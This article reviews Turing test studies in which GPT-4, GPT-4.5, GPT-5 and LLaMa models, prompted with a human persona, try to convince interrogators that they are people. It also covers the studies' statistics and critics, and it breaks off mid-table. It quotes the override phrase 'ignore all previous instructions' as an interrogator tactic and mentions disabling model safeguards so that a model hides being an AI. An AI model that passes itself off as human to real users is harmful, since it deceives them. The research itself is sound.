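# Jones and Bergen's Turing test studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and their critics

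## What counts as passing, and the first studies of GPT-4

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a witness, then judges whether it is a person or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, and for most of the time since, no machine did well at it. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that stopped in 2020, never awarded its grand prize. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent text, made the test interesting again.

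Between 2023 and 2026, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran a series of Turing tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. In their best-known result, from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), interrogators who chatted with a person and GPT-4.5 side by side picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. In their earlier studies of GPT-4, Jones and Bergen had already faced the difficulty of deciding what percentage counts as a pass and how anyone could show that people can't tell a difference.

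### Turing's game and its two modern forms

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game called the imitation game, because he thought arguing over the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them written questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most later writers use a simpler version, in which the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and has to find the human.

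That version is the three-party test, in which one interrogator talks to a human witness and a machine witness at the same time. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Both GPT-4 studies used the two-party form, which is easier to run because it needs fewer people online at once.

A two-party test gives each kind of witness a pass rate, the share of its games in which interrogators judge it human. (Jones and Bergen call this the "success rate" in their first study.) Real people have a pass rate too, and it is far below 100%. A three-party test gives a win rate, the share of games in which interrogators pick the machine as the human. Interrogators choose between the machine and the person in each game, so the two win rates add up to 100%.

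### Four standards for passing

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Some later discussions have therefore used a 30% rate of fooling interrogators as the pass mark, but it's a poor one. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, called it arbitrary and doubted that Turing meant it as a definition of success; he was predicting how far computing would advance. The mark is also very low. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in the user's messages and returns pieces of them inside stock phrases, came within three percentage points of it in Jones and Bergen's first released figures.

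A more common standard is 50%, because interrogators who call a machine human half the time are doing no better than chance at detecting it. In *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) pointed out a weakness in this standard. A witness could meet it by revealing nothing, since interrogators would then have to guess.

In a two-party test, matching human witnesses is harder than being judged human half the time, because interrogators usually call real people human more often than that. Jones and Bergen worried that the comparison might be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive while people need only be honest. On one reading of Turing's original game, a man and a machine both pretend to be women, so both have to deceive. But the interrogator then doesn't know that a machine may be present, and someone trying to work out a witness's sex will ask quite different questions.

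The most demanding standard is a rate significantly above chance, or above the human rate. Indistinguishability does not require a rate that high, and Jones and Bergen conceded that the standard is stricter than it needs to be in theory, but it is attractive for statistical reasons.

In a three-party test, the 50% standard and human parity are the same, because if a machine wins half the games, people win the other half. In a two-party test, a machine can meet the 50% standard and still be judged human less often than people are. Most of what is disputable about the GPT-4 results concerns this difference.

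### Confirming a null result

Experiments are usually designed to show a difference, such as patients on a drug recovering faster than patients not taking it. A significance test then measures how surprising that difference would be if the drug did nothing. Under the 50% standard, however, a machine passes a Turing test when the experimenter finds no significant difference from 50%, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. If a machine really fools people 30% of the time and the experimenter runs only ten games, a standard test at the 5% level will find no significant difference about 85% of the time, and the machine will pass. Bored or careless interrogators would also make a real difference harder to detect.

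Jones and Bergen addressed this by including ELIZA as a manipulation check, which shows whether the experiment could detect a difference if there were one. Interrogators should be able to identify so weak an opponent as a machine. If they can identify ELIZA but not GPT-4, inattention or a tiny sample can't fully explain the result. For the 2024 study, they decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and GPT-4's was not.

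ELIZA's 22% pass rate shows that the experiment could detect a witness that is easy to catch, but the same experiment could still miss a true rate of 45%. With 100 games per witness, as in the 2024 study, a pass rate must fall to about 40% before it differs significantly from 50%. A stricter design would set in advance the largest difference from 50% that could be ignored, and then show that the true rate lies within that range.

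### The public study of 2023

The first study ran on a public website, turingtest.live, and Jones and Bergen recruited volunteers through social media. The site randomly paired each visitor with another visitor or a machine. When it paired two visitors, it randomly assigned one as interrogator and the other as witness; a visitor paired with a machine was always the interrogator. The game looked like an ordinary messaging app. Each game lasted at most five minutes, messages were limited to 300 characters, and players could not paste text. Machine replies were delayed to imitate typing, and the wait before a game with a machine matched recent waits for human partners, so that a quick start did not reveal that the partner was a machine.

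The machine witnesses were ELIZA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two GPT models were tested with many different prompts, the written instructions that a model receives before the conversation. One prompt, code-named Juliet, cast the model as a ruthlessly Machiavellian artificial intelligence and advised it to be blunt, make frequent typing errors and seem not to care, on the theory that machines give themselves away by trying too hard. An algorithm assigned more games to the witnesses that were doing well, which is an efficient way to find a good prompt but leaves the bad ones with too few games for reliable figures.

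The final version of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), for the computational linguistics conference NAACL, reported that GPT-4 passed 49.7% of the time with its best prompt, about the same as a coin toss. Human witnesses passed 66% of the time, ELIZA 22% and GPT-3.5 at most 20%. GPT-4's results depended heavily on its instructions, and its pass rate with other prompts was far lower, down to 6%.

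The October 2023 preprint has different figures, including the 41% that is sometimes quoted as the result. It analyzed 1,405 games from a pool of 652 participants. The best GPT-4 prompt was judged human in 41% of its games, compared with 63% for humans, 27% for ELIZA and 14% for the best GPT-3.5 prompt. Some of these rates came from few games. The best GPT-4 prompt had 79, the best GPT-3.5 prompt had 21, and a GPT-4 prompt that scored 6% had 17. Jones and Bergen concluded that they had no evidence that GPT-4 passes, because no machine had reached 50% or matched the human rate.

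The two versions also differ on whether experience helps interrogators. In the preprint, neither knowledge of language models nor the number of games played had a significant effect on interrogators' accuracy. In the final version, Jones and Bergen found that both were associated with higher accuracy. The preprint's sample may well have been too small to show the effect.

In the final version, the verdict changed from "no evidence" to ambiguous, which seems right. The best prompt's pass rate of 49.7% is well above Turing's 30% and almost exactly 50%, but sixteen points below the human rate. The figure comes from 855 games, so its margin of error is about three or four points.

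The meaning of the figure is less certain. The volunteers probably over-represented young men with postgraduate degrees and an interest in the subject. Nobody paid them or rewarded a good performance, and some human witnesses posed as bots for fun. This lowers the human pass rate and may also raise the machines' pass rate, since some interrogators came to treat odd behaviour as a sign of a person fooling around. Jones and Bergen wrote in the preprint that a compelling claim would need systems and criteria registered in advance, random sampling of participants and a correction for the number of prompts tried.

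### The preregistered study of 2024

Their next study met some of the criteria on that list. Jones and Bergen registered five hypotheses and then recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. A fifth of them served as human witnesses. The rest were interrogators, and each played one game against a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Because they played only once, they couldn't grow suspicious after a run of machine opponents, as visitors to the public site could.

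Both GPT models received the same persona prompt, a set of instructions on what character to play and how to type, adapted from the best prompt in the public study. The character was young, a bit sassy and not very invested in the game, typed mostly in lowercase with some misspellings, was bad at maths and knew only one language. The prompt also included details a real participant would have known, including a name, a US city, the local time there, the fee for the task, recent news and the top songs of the week.

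The pass rate was 54% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5, 67% for human witnesses and 22% for ELIZA. ELIZA's rate was significantly below chance, as the manipulation check required. GPT-4's did not differ significantly from 50%, so it passed under the rule set beforehand. Jones and Bergen report two different test results for this comparison, z = 0.14 with p = 0.482 in the results section and z = 0.799 with p = 0.424 in the methods. A pass rate of 54 out of 100 gives the figures in the methods, but the conclusion is the same either way. They estimate that GPT-4's true pass rate probably lies between 44% and 63%, which is a wide range.

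Interrogators don't seem to have been simply guessing, since those who took GPT-4 for a person were 73% confident on average. The low pass rate for humans is also less surprising given that people who expect machines to be convincing will start to suspect other people.

Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but they found no significant difference. In the earlier public study, GPT-3.5 had never got above 20%, which was lower than ELIZA. The new study changed both the prompt and the population, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but a thirty-point jump for an older model suggests that the pass rate depends on much besides the model's power.

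### Could people distinguish GPT-4 from a human?

The title of the 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, claims more than its results support. Interrogators judged 67% of the people and 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses to be human, so they identified GPT-4 correctly 46% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would be right (67 + 46) / 2 = 56.5% of the time, which is poor but better than the 50% expected from guessing.

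Interrogators' average accuracy across human and machine witnesses is 50% plus half the gap between the human pass rate and the machine's. As a group, they can therefore tell the two apart if and only if humans pass more often. Jones and Bergen found that human witnesses did pass significantly more often than GPT-4 (z = 2.42, p = 0.017), as their registered hypotheses had predicted. So although GPT-4 passed by the 50% standard, the same data provide significant evidence that people can distinguish it from a human, if only slightly.

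The study supports the narrower claim that an interrogator talking to GPT-4 is about as likely to say "human" as "machine". This could be true even if interrogators were good at telling people from machines. If they had recognised every real person and still split evenly on GPT-4, GPT-4 would have passed by the same rule, and the interrogators would have been right 75% of the time.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the version for the conference FAccT, kept the 2024 title but softened the claim. The 2024 abstract claimed the first robust demonstration that any artificial system passes a two-party test, and the 2025 abstract qualifies this with "on some interpretations". The new version also adds a replication with undergraduates, in which the newer model GPT-4o, using the same prompt, had a pass rate of 77%, compared with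 71% for the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen cite this 77% in the PNAS paper. The title fits this result much better, though for a different model, because the interrogators' accuracy, by the formula, was 47%.

| Pass rate | Public study, preprint | Public study, final version | Prolific study, 2024 | Undergraduates, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human witnesses | 63% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4, best or only prompt | 41% | 49.7% | 54% | 77% (GPT-4o) |
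| GPT-3.5, best or only prompt | 14% | 20% | 50% | not reported |
| ELIZA | 27% | 22% | 22% | not reported |
| Interrogator accuracy with equal numbers of humans and GPT-4 (or GPT-4o) | 61% | 58% | 56.5% | 47% |

### Why pass rates and win rates do not compare

A pass rate depends on both how human the witness seems and how ready the interrogator is to say "human". An interrogator who believes everybody would give every witness a pass rate of 100%. In a three-party test, where one witness must be the machine, the same interrogator would produce a win rate of about 50%.

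The same GPT-4 system, judged by the same people, could pass 54% of the time when judged alone but win only about 40% of the time when judged side by side with a person. This rough estimate assumes that each witness leaves an impression of humanlikeness, meaning how well it fits the interrogator's idea of how a person behaves. It also assumes that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for people and for GPT-4, and that the interrogator says "human" whenever the impression passes a fixed threshold. Pass rates of 67% for people and 54% for GPT-4 then put the centres of the curves about 0.34 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the person would make the stronger impression in about 60% of side-by-side comparisons (the normal probability for 0.34 divided by √2).

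The real drop might be larger. Jones and Bergen expected the three-party form to be harder for machines, partly because the interrogator can compare the machine's answers with those of a real person rather than an imagined one. They took doing well in a two-party test to show that a model is easy to mistake for a human, and winning half its three-party games to show that it is indistinguishable from one.

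GPT-4o's 77% and GPT-4.5's 73% are not directly comparable, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model did slightly worse. The 77% was a pass rate, compared with 71% for humans, and by the same rough conversion it comes to a win rate of about 55%. The 73% was already a win rate, with the human witnesses winning the other 27%.

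## The three-party tests of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The 73% win rate combines the results of two studies with the same design, one on undergraduates at UC San Diego and one on people from Prolific. Jones and Bergen first reported both studies in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They added a third study to the 2026 version in *PNAS*, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5 and games three times as long. Nearly 500 people took part in the three studies.

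### One game, step by step

A game begins in an online lobby, where the software pairs two participants and makes one the interrogator and the other the human witness. It then picks a machine as the second witness. The interrogator sees two chat panels side by side, one for each witness.

The interrogator sends the first message in each panel. Players can send only one message at a time, and neither witness can see the other's conversation. As in the public study of GPT-4, messages are limited to 300 characters and the software delays the machine's replies. The delay grows with the length of the previous message and of the reply, roughly matching the time a person would take to read the message and type the reply.

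Messaging stops after five minutes, but interrogators can end the game sooner if they have already decided. They then choose which witness was the human, rate their confidence on a slider from 0% (a total guess) to 100%, and type their reasons. They get some practice over several games, but nobody tells them whether they were right.

Interrogators usually had little evidence when they made their decision. The median game took 4.2 minutes and the median conversation had 8 messages, so an interrogator typically saw about four replies from each witness.

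Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as witness. As interrogators, they faced GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, once each with the same persona prompt. In another round they faced one of these two models without the persona, and in the remaining round they faced a weak control, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona. The two models with the persona therefore each played about twice as many games as any other machine witness.

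The undergraduate study came first, with 126 students who took part for course credit and were 21 years old on average. The Prolific study repeated it with 158 people, whose average age was 39. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. (Their methods section lists 445 undergraduate games, two fewer than their results table, but this makes no difference to any conclusion.)

### The two prompts

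Both prompts gave the model the same background, including the instructions that human participants had read, a description of the game's interface, and news from after the model's training data ended. They also included facts that everyone in each group would know, such as the fee on Prolific or the psychology courses then running at UC San Diego.

The no-persona prompt added little to this. It told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and gave it an aim: "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It did not explain how to be convincing.

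To make the model convincing, Jones and Bergen used a persona prompt that had it play an introverted 19-year-old who follows internet culture and uses slang. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a later project that uses the transcripts to test whether language models can spot the machine, describes the character as a college student who is "introverted, chill, nerdy, and into internet culture". The character also gives very short replies and doesn't know much. A model that answered every question fully and correctly would stand out, since hardly any 19-year-old could do that.

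Jones and Bergen chose this combination by testing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping the best performers. They then registered their hypotheses and collected new data, so this selection could not inflate the final figures. But the win rates are for the best combinations they had found, and other prompts might do much worse.

### Which machines passed

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | Games |
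|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups (z = 3.86 for the undergraduates and z = 5.87 on Prolific, both p < 0.001). This is the best-supported result in the series of studies, because it doesn't rest on failing to find a difference, and careless guessing would only have pulled the win rate towards 50%. With 254 games, the true rate is probably between about 67% and 78%.

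LLaMa's 56% is harder to interpret because it averages two different results. On Prolific, LLaMa with the persona clearly beat the human witnesses (z = 3.42, p < 0.001). Among the undergraduates, it won 49 of 108 games, which is not significantly different from 50%, so it passed by the rule Jones and Bergen had registered. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the true rate against students could well be 40%.

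Without the persona, both models scored significantly below 50% among the undergraduates but not among the Prolific participants, so they technically met the 50% standard on Prolific. GPT-4.5 did so narrowly, winning 32 of its 76 games; with two fewer wins, it would have been significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen conclude that the models did not robustly pass without the persona, which is fair given that they passed in one group and failed in the other.

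The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18. Bergen said in UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Whether this reliance on instructions undermines the result is disputed.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4o only without a persona, so its 21% is weak evidence of how it compares with GPT-4.5 as a model. With a persona, GPT-4o had slightly outscored the human witnesses in the earlier two-party test.

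ELIZA served as the manipulation check. Its win rate was significantly below chance in both groups, so interrogators could identify it. Jones and Bergen also used it to test whether the language models' success could be due to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities. If it were, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa should have done no better than ELIZA. With the persona, both did far better in each group (p < 0.001). Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either group, and LLaMa did so only on Prolific.

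The striking comparison between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 without a persona is partly due to small samples. Jones and Bergen tested each group separately. In the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133, a difference that would be significant at about p = 0.03. Even with minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 was probably somewhat more convincing than a chatbot from the 1960s, though by less than one would expect.

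Across all 1,023 games, interrogators correctly identified the human 53% of the time. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, got a similar figure, 54.58%, when they filtered the released transcripts for their work on making models more humanlike. Both figures are averages over very different opponents, so neither means that interrogators had a slight edge over every machine. They were right 77% of the time against ELIZA and 27% against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

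### Students and Prolific workers

Every machine did worse against the students than against the people on Prolific, and for LLaMa with the persona the gap was about twenty points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students share more common ground. Students could ask each other about the latest slang or where to eat on campus, while a machine could draw only on its prompt. The students may also have been better judges of the persona, since they were close to its age. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two thirds of games.

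People on Prolific were also more likely to ask about emotions or ask the witness to say something taboo, while students more often set problems in logic and maths. These differences don't account for the gap, because students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared.

Within each group, age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect on interrogators' accuracy. On Prolific, accuracy was related to gender, the number of games the interrogator had completed and how intelligent they thought AI was, but none of these relationships appeared among the students. Jones and Bergen examined these variables without a hypothesis in advance, and when researchers check that many, a few will usually come out significant by chance.

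Student interrogators who thought they had done well generally had, but how well Prolific interrogators thought they had done was unrelated to their actual performance.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four replies from each witness is not much, and there was weak evidence in the five-minute studies that more time would help. Interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa (z = 2.50, p = 0.013), but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA (z = −2.07, p = 0.038), and there was no significant relationship across all the machines. These results are hard to interpret because interrogators could stop when they liked. Those who recognized ELIZA as a machine at once had no reason to continue, so the long games against it were probably mostly ones in which the interrogator was unsure.

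In the third study, Jones and Bergen therefore made every game last the full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, and each played two rounds as interrogator and two as witness. After exclusions, 396 games remained. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5, the closest substitute they could find. They gave both GPT-5 and LLaMa the persona prompt and again used ELIZA as the manipulation check.

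| Machine witness | Win rate | Wins | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 59% | 89 | 150 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 84 | 151 |
| ELIZA | 17% | 16 | 95 |

Both language models passed, since neither win rate was significantly below 50%, and interrogators identified ELIZA 83% of the time. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.023 before Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple tests and 0.05, the usual threshold, afterwards. LLaMa's lead was not significant (p = 0.17). The longer test therefore supports the claim that people can't reliably pick out these models, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the models seem more human than people do.

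GPT-5's 59% was 17 points below the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored on Prolific. The time limit was ten minutes longer and the model was different, so either change could explain the drop. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a better comparison because they played in both versions. On Prolific, LLaMa with the persona fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is significant by itself, but together they suggest that interrogators do get a little better with more time. Interrogators might equally have become warier of chatbots between the two studies.

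Within the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no effect on interrogators' accuracy against any of the machines. If extra conversation helps, the benefit is small enough for a study of this size to miss, and interrogators still did not identify the human more than half the time against either language model.

### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the five-minute games by the strategies interrogators used and the reasons they gave. A game could fall into several categories.

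| Strategy | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Questions about opinions, emotions, humour and experiences | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness is human | 19% |
| Checking awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's interface | 13% |
| Testing knowledge and reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Most interrogators treated the game as an ordinary chat with a stranger. Few set the kind of arithmetic and chess problems that Turing had imagined.

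Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it.

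These are correlations, so the strategies may not have caused the difference in accuracy. Jones and Bergen note that people who think of trying a jailbreak may simply be better at the game. An interrogator who already suspects one witness also has more reason to try a trick on it. Both tactics were rare, so the estimates of how well they worked are imprecise. To find out whether they help, an experimenter would have to assign them to interrogators at random.

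### The reasons they gave

Interrogators' most common reasons concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or one witness's more "humanly" language. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, such as whether it flowed or a witness kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators reported only a gut feeling. Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often.

Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the interrogator mentioned how a witness handled questions, for example that it always asked one back, or judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI should know. The second cue is awkward for a language model, which has to hide most of what it knows to seem human. The same caution applies to these reasons as to strategies, perhaps more strongly, because interrogators wrote them down after reaching a verdict and may not have known what swayed them.

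In one game that Jones and Bergen published, an interrogator on Prolific decided with 87% confidence that witness A was the human and witness B was not. The interrogator explained, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." Witness A was GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, and B was a person. The interrogator had suspected that one witness was imitating a human, but chose the wrong one, and the explanation didn't cite any particular answer that could have been checked.

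Interrogators were also wrong in the preprint's three other example games, with confidence between 80% and 87%. One chose LLaMa without a persona because it "gave specific answers instead of more vague answers". Another chose ELIZA over a real person, commenting "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". The four examples are not representative, since interrogators were right in slightly more than half of all games.

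## Objections to the method and tests with other designs

Most objections to the GPT-4.5 result come from a suspicion that the model would have failed a tougher test. Several groups have run tests that were tougher in some respect, and the machine usually lost badly. But these groups also used different models and prompts, so their results are hard to compare with Jones and Bergen's.

### Time

Jones and Bergen treat five minutes as the length Turing suggested. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that Turing never set a limit. They are right about the text, since Turing mentions five minutes only in his prediction about future computers. The interrogator also has less than five minutes with each witness, because the time is divided between two.

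The main reply is the 15-minute test, which GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed. Whether 15 minutes is enough depends partly on how long people take when they have no time limit. In games without one, Temtsin and colleagues found that interrogators took a median of 12 minutes to tell a computer from a person, and about nine in ten finished within 23 minutes. A five-minute limit would have cut short nearly all of these games, and a 15-minute limit at most two in five.

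It is less clear that the extra time makes people more accurate. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short limits may explain why machines passed elsewhere, yet they found no significant relationship between the length of a game and the interrogator's accuracy (p = 0.17). However, their interrogators made only one mistake about the computer, so there was almost no variation in accuracy to explain. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues found that judges in live games correctly identified a LLaMA model more often as the number of exchanges grew.

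Jones and Bergen accept that a test lasting an hour or more might be more demanding, but they have not run one. In a long conversation, a model playing an invented character has many more chances to contradict itself. The 15-minute test makes it unlikely that the models passed only because interrogators were rushed, but it can't show how the models would do in conversations lasting hours.

### Judges

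The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling many people is not the same as fooling a trained judge. This is a good objection to any claim that nobody can tell the machine from a person. It doesn't work as an objection to calling this a Turing test, because Turing said in a 1952 broadcast, which Temtsin and colleagues quote, that the judges "should not be expert" about machines.

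Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who knew more about language models were no more accurate. But these interrogators were students and Prolific workers who reported their own knowledge, and Jones and Bergen recruited no experts. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine-written answers better than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. These experts only read answers and finished conversations, and they might have done even better if they could have asked their own questions.

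Practice seems to help less. Zhang and colleagues told judges after each training trial whether they had been right, but the judges improved only slightly afterwards, and not significantly. The training was short, so longer training might still help.

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticize Jones and Bergen for offering interrogators no bonus for a correct answer and not quizzing participants to check that they understood the rules. They see it as a sign of trouble that nearly a quarter of interrogators failed to identify ELIZA.

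Inattention can't explain GPT-4.5's win rate, though. Suppose that every attentive interrogator caught ELIZA and the rest guessed at random. ELIZA's 23% win rate would then mean that about 46% of interrogators were guessing. Guessers would pick GPT-4.5 half the time, so attentive interrogators must have picked it about 93% of the time for its overall win rate to reach 73%. This assumption overstates the guessing, because some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA. For LLaMa among the undergraduates, the same assumption lowers the win rate from 45% overall to about 43% among attentive interrogators, so inattention could have helped LLaMa to pass there.

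Rahimov and colleagues also worry that participants swapped roles, met several machines in a row, and got worse at detecting them as they went on. Jones and Bergen found that the number of games played had an effect only among Prolific participants. In the 15-minute study, each person was an interrogator only twice, and both language models still passed.

### The persona

The exploratory search for a good persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 a kind of coaching that the human witnesses never had, though it did not inflate the 73% rate at which interrogators judged the model to be human.

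Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some sort. People wrote the rules that ELIZA follows, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, and Jones and Bergen don't think this would change the conclusion much.

That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed with this prompt. The combination of model and prompt also matters in practice, since anyone trying to pass off a chatbot as a person would write a prompt for it. But Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily work out how to seem human on their own. The 73% therefore partly reflects the skill of the experimenters, who had learned from earlier studies what kind of character convinces people.

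Temtsin and colleagues compare the prompts in the earlier GPT-4 study with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose developers gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges may have excused its poor conversation because of that character. In a three-party test, a chatbot needs more than a judge's leniency to pass, because the interrogator must also decide that the real person is the machine.

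The human witnesses' lack of coaching matters more for the finding that GPT-4.5 beat them. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched it if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Researchers could easily test this by giving half the human witnesses the persona prompt. If the coached witnesses did as well as GPT-4.5, its lead would seem to come from playing a well-chosen character against people who were being themselves, though interrogators would still be unable to pick out the machine.

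### Statistics

LLaMa's result among the undergraduates shows that a pass can be weak evidence if it only requires a win rate not significantly different from chance. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games (45.4%). The standard error is √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108), about 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 55%. That range includes 50%, or chance, but it also includes 40%, a rate at which interrogators would be right three times in five.

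A machine with a true win rate of 40% would pass a test of this size about a third of the time. If the rule had required evidence that the rate was above 40%, LLaMa would have failed with the students. Narrowing the confidence interval to five points either way would take about 385 games.

(Jones and Bergen print two z values for these 49 wins, −0.961 with p = 0.08 and −0.193 with p = 0.83. The counts give the first z value, but with a one-sided p of about 0.17. The second has the size of the standard error on the log-odds scale and is probably a misprint. LLaMa's result is not significant on any of these figures.)

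GPT-4.5's above-chance result does not have this problem, but Rahimov and colleagues distrust any such result. Writing about the earlier GPT-4 study, they argue that a machine should never do better than 50%, so a higher figure means that the experiment went wrong. Their argument assumes that all people are equally convincing. As Jones and Bergen point out, if two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time. GPT-4.5 played one character in all its persona games, against many different people, and that character was more convincing than most of them.

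### Tests that machines failed

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions closely. They recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, excluded students and staff in computer science and philosophy, and let each person play only once. The interrogator sat in one room with a laptop for each witness, took as long as necessary, and then stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" or "HUMAN" on each laptop. In separate games, a man pretending to be a woman played against a woman, as in Turing's original game, to give a benchmark for the machine.

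Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games but identified the man in only 16 of 37. Men fooled the interrogators 57% of the time, and the computer fooled them 3% of the time. (One sentence in the results swaps the two games' figures.) The men's rate did not differ significantly from 50%, so using Turing's benchmark instead of the usual one makes little difference here.

The prompt may explain much of the model's poor result. It cast the model as a student at the university but told it to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", seldom ask a question back, and make frequent grammatical mistakes. Jones and Bergen's persona, a teenager who used slang, was nearly the opposite. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, but a language model can't do that on instruction, so the replies may have arrived suspiciously fast unless the software added a delay. Temtsin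 and colleagues think that their result may extend to other language models, but a test of one older model with one prompt is weak evidence for that.

Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría had reported a similar failure in 2025 from a much smaller test of ChatGPT-4, with ten games of seven minutes each. Interrogators were right in nine of them, and said they recognized the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test and Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had yet run a minimally serious one. The reported figure of 0.98% is the probability that someone who was guessing would get exactly nine out of ten right, not ChatGPT-4's probability of passing, as Temtsin and colleagues describe it. The probability of getting nine or more right by guessing is 1.07%. That is good evidence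 that these interrogators did better than chance, but their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Rahimov and colleagues put the same model through two designs. In their simple test, each participant chatted for two minutes with a single partner, always the machine, and then gave a verdict. In their enhanced test, the participant talked to a person and the machine at the same time for five minutes. Both people had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both doubled their $0.50 pay if the interrogator was right. With a prompt telling the model to behave like a person, interrogators caught it 44% of the time in the simple test and 71% in the enhanced one. Without the prompt, they caught it 68% and 93% of the time. (The printed chi-squared values don't match the counts, but both differences remain significant when recalculated.)

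They conclude that a richer test exposes the machine. It probably does, but they changed the form, length, pay and screening together, so their results don't show which change mattered. Moving from a two-party to a three-party test would by itself have changed the figures. They can't estimate by how much, because the simple test had no human partners and therefore no human pass rate.

Their model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about 1/400 as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. With the prompt, it still won 9 of its 31 enhanced games, which seems like a lot for such a small model against people with money at stake.

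Zhang and colleagues published *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Most of their judges read completed material. In the conversation task, they recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, so they would be right 56.5% of the time with equal numbers of each. In live three-party games played on phones, however, judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in typing speed and reply length helped the judges, as did refusals in which the model might reveal that it was an AI. When they replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with LLaMA-3-70B and disabled the safeguards, judges started making mistakes.

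| Three-party test | Machine | Time limit | Games | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
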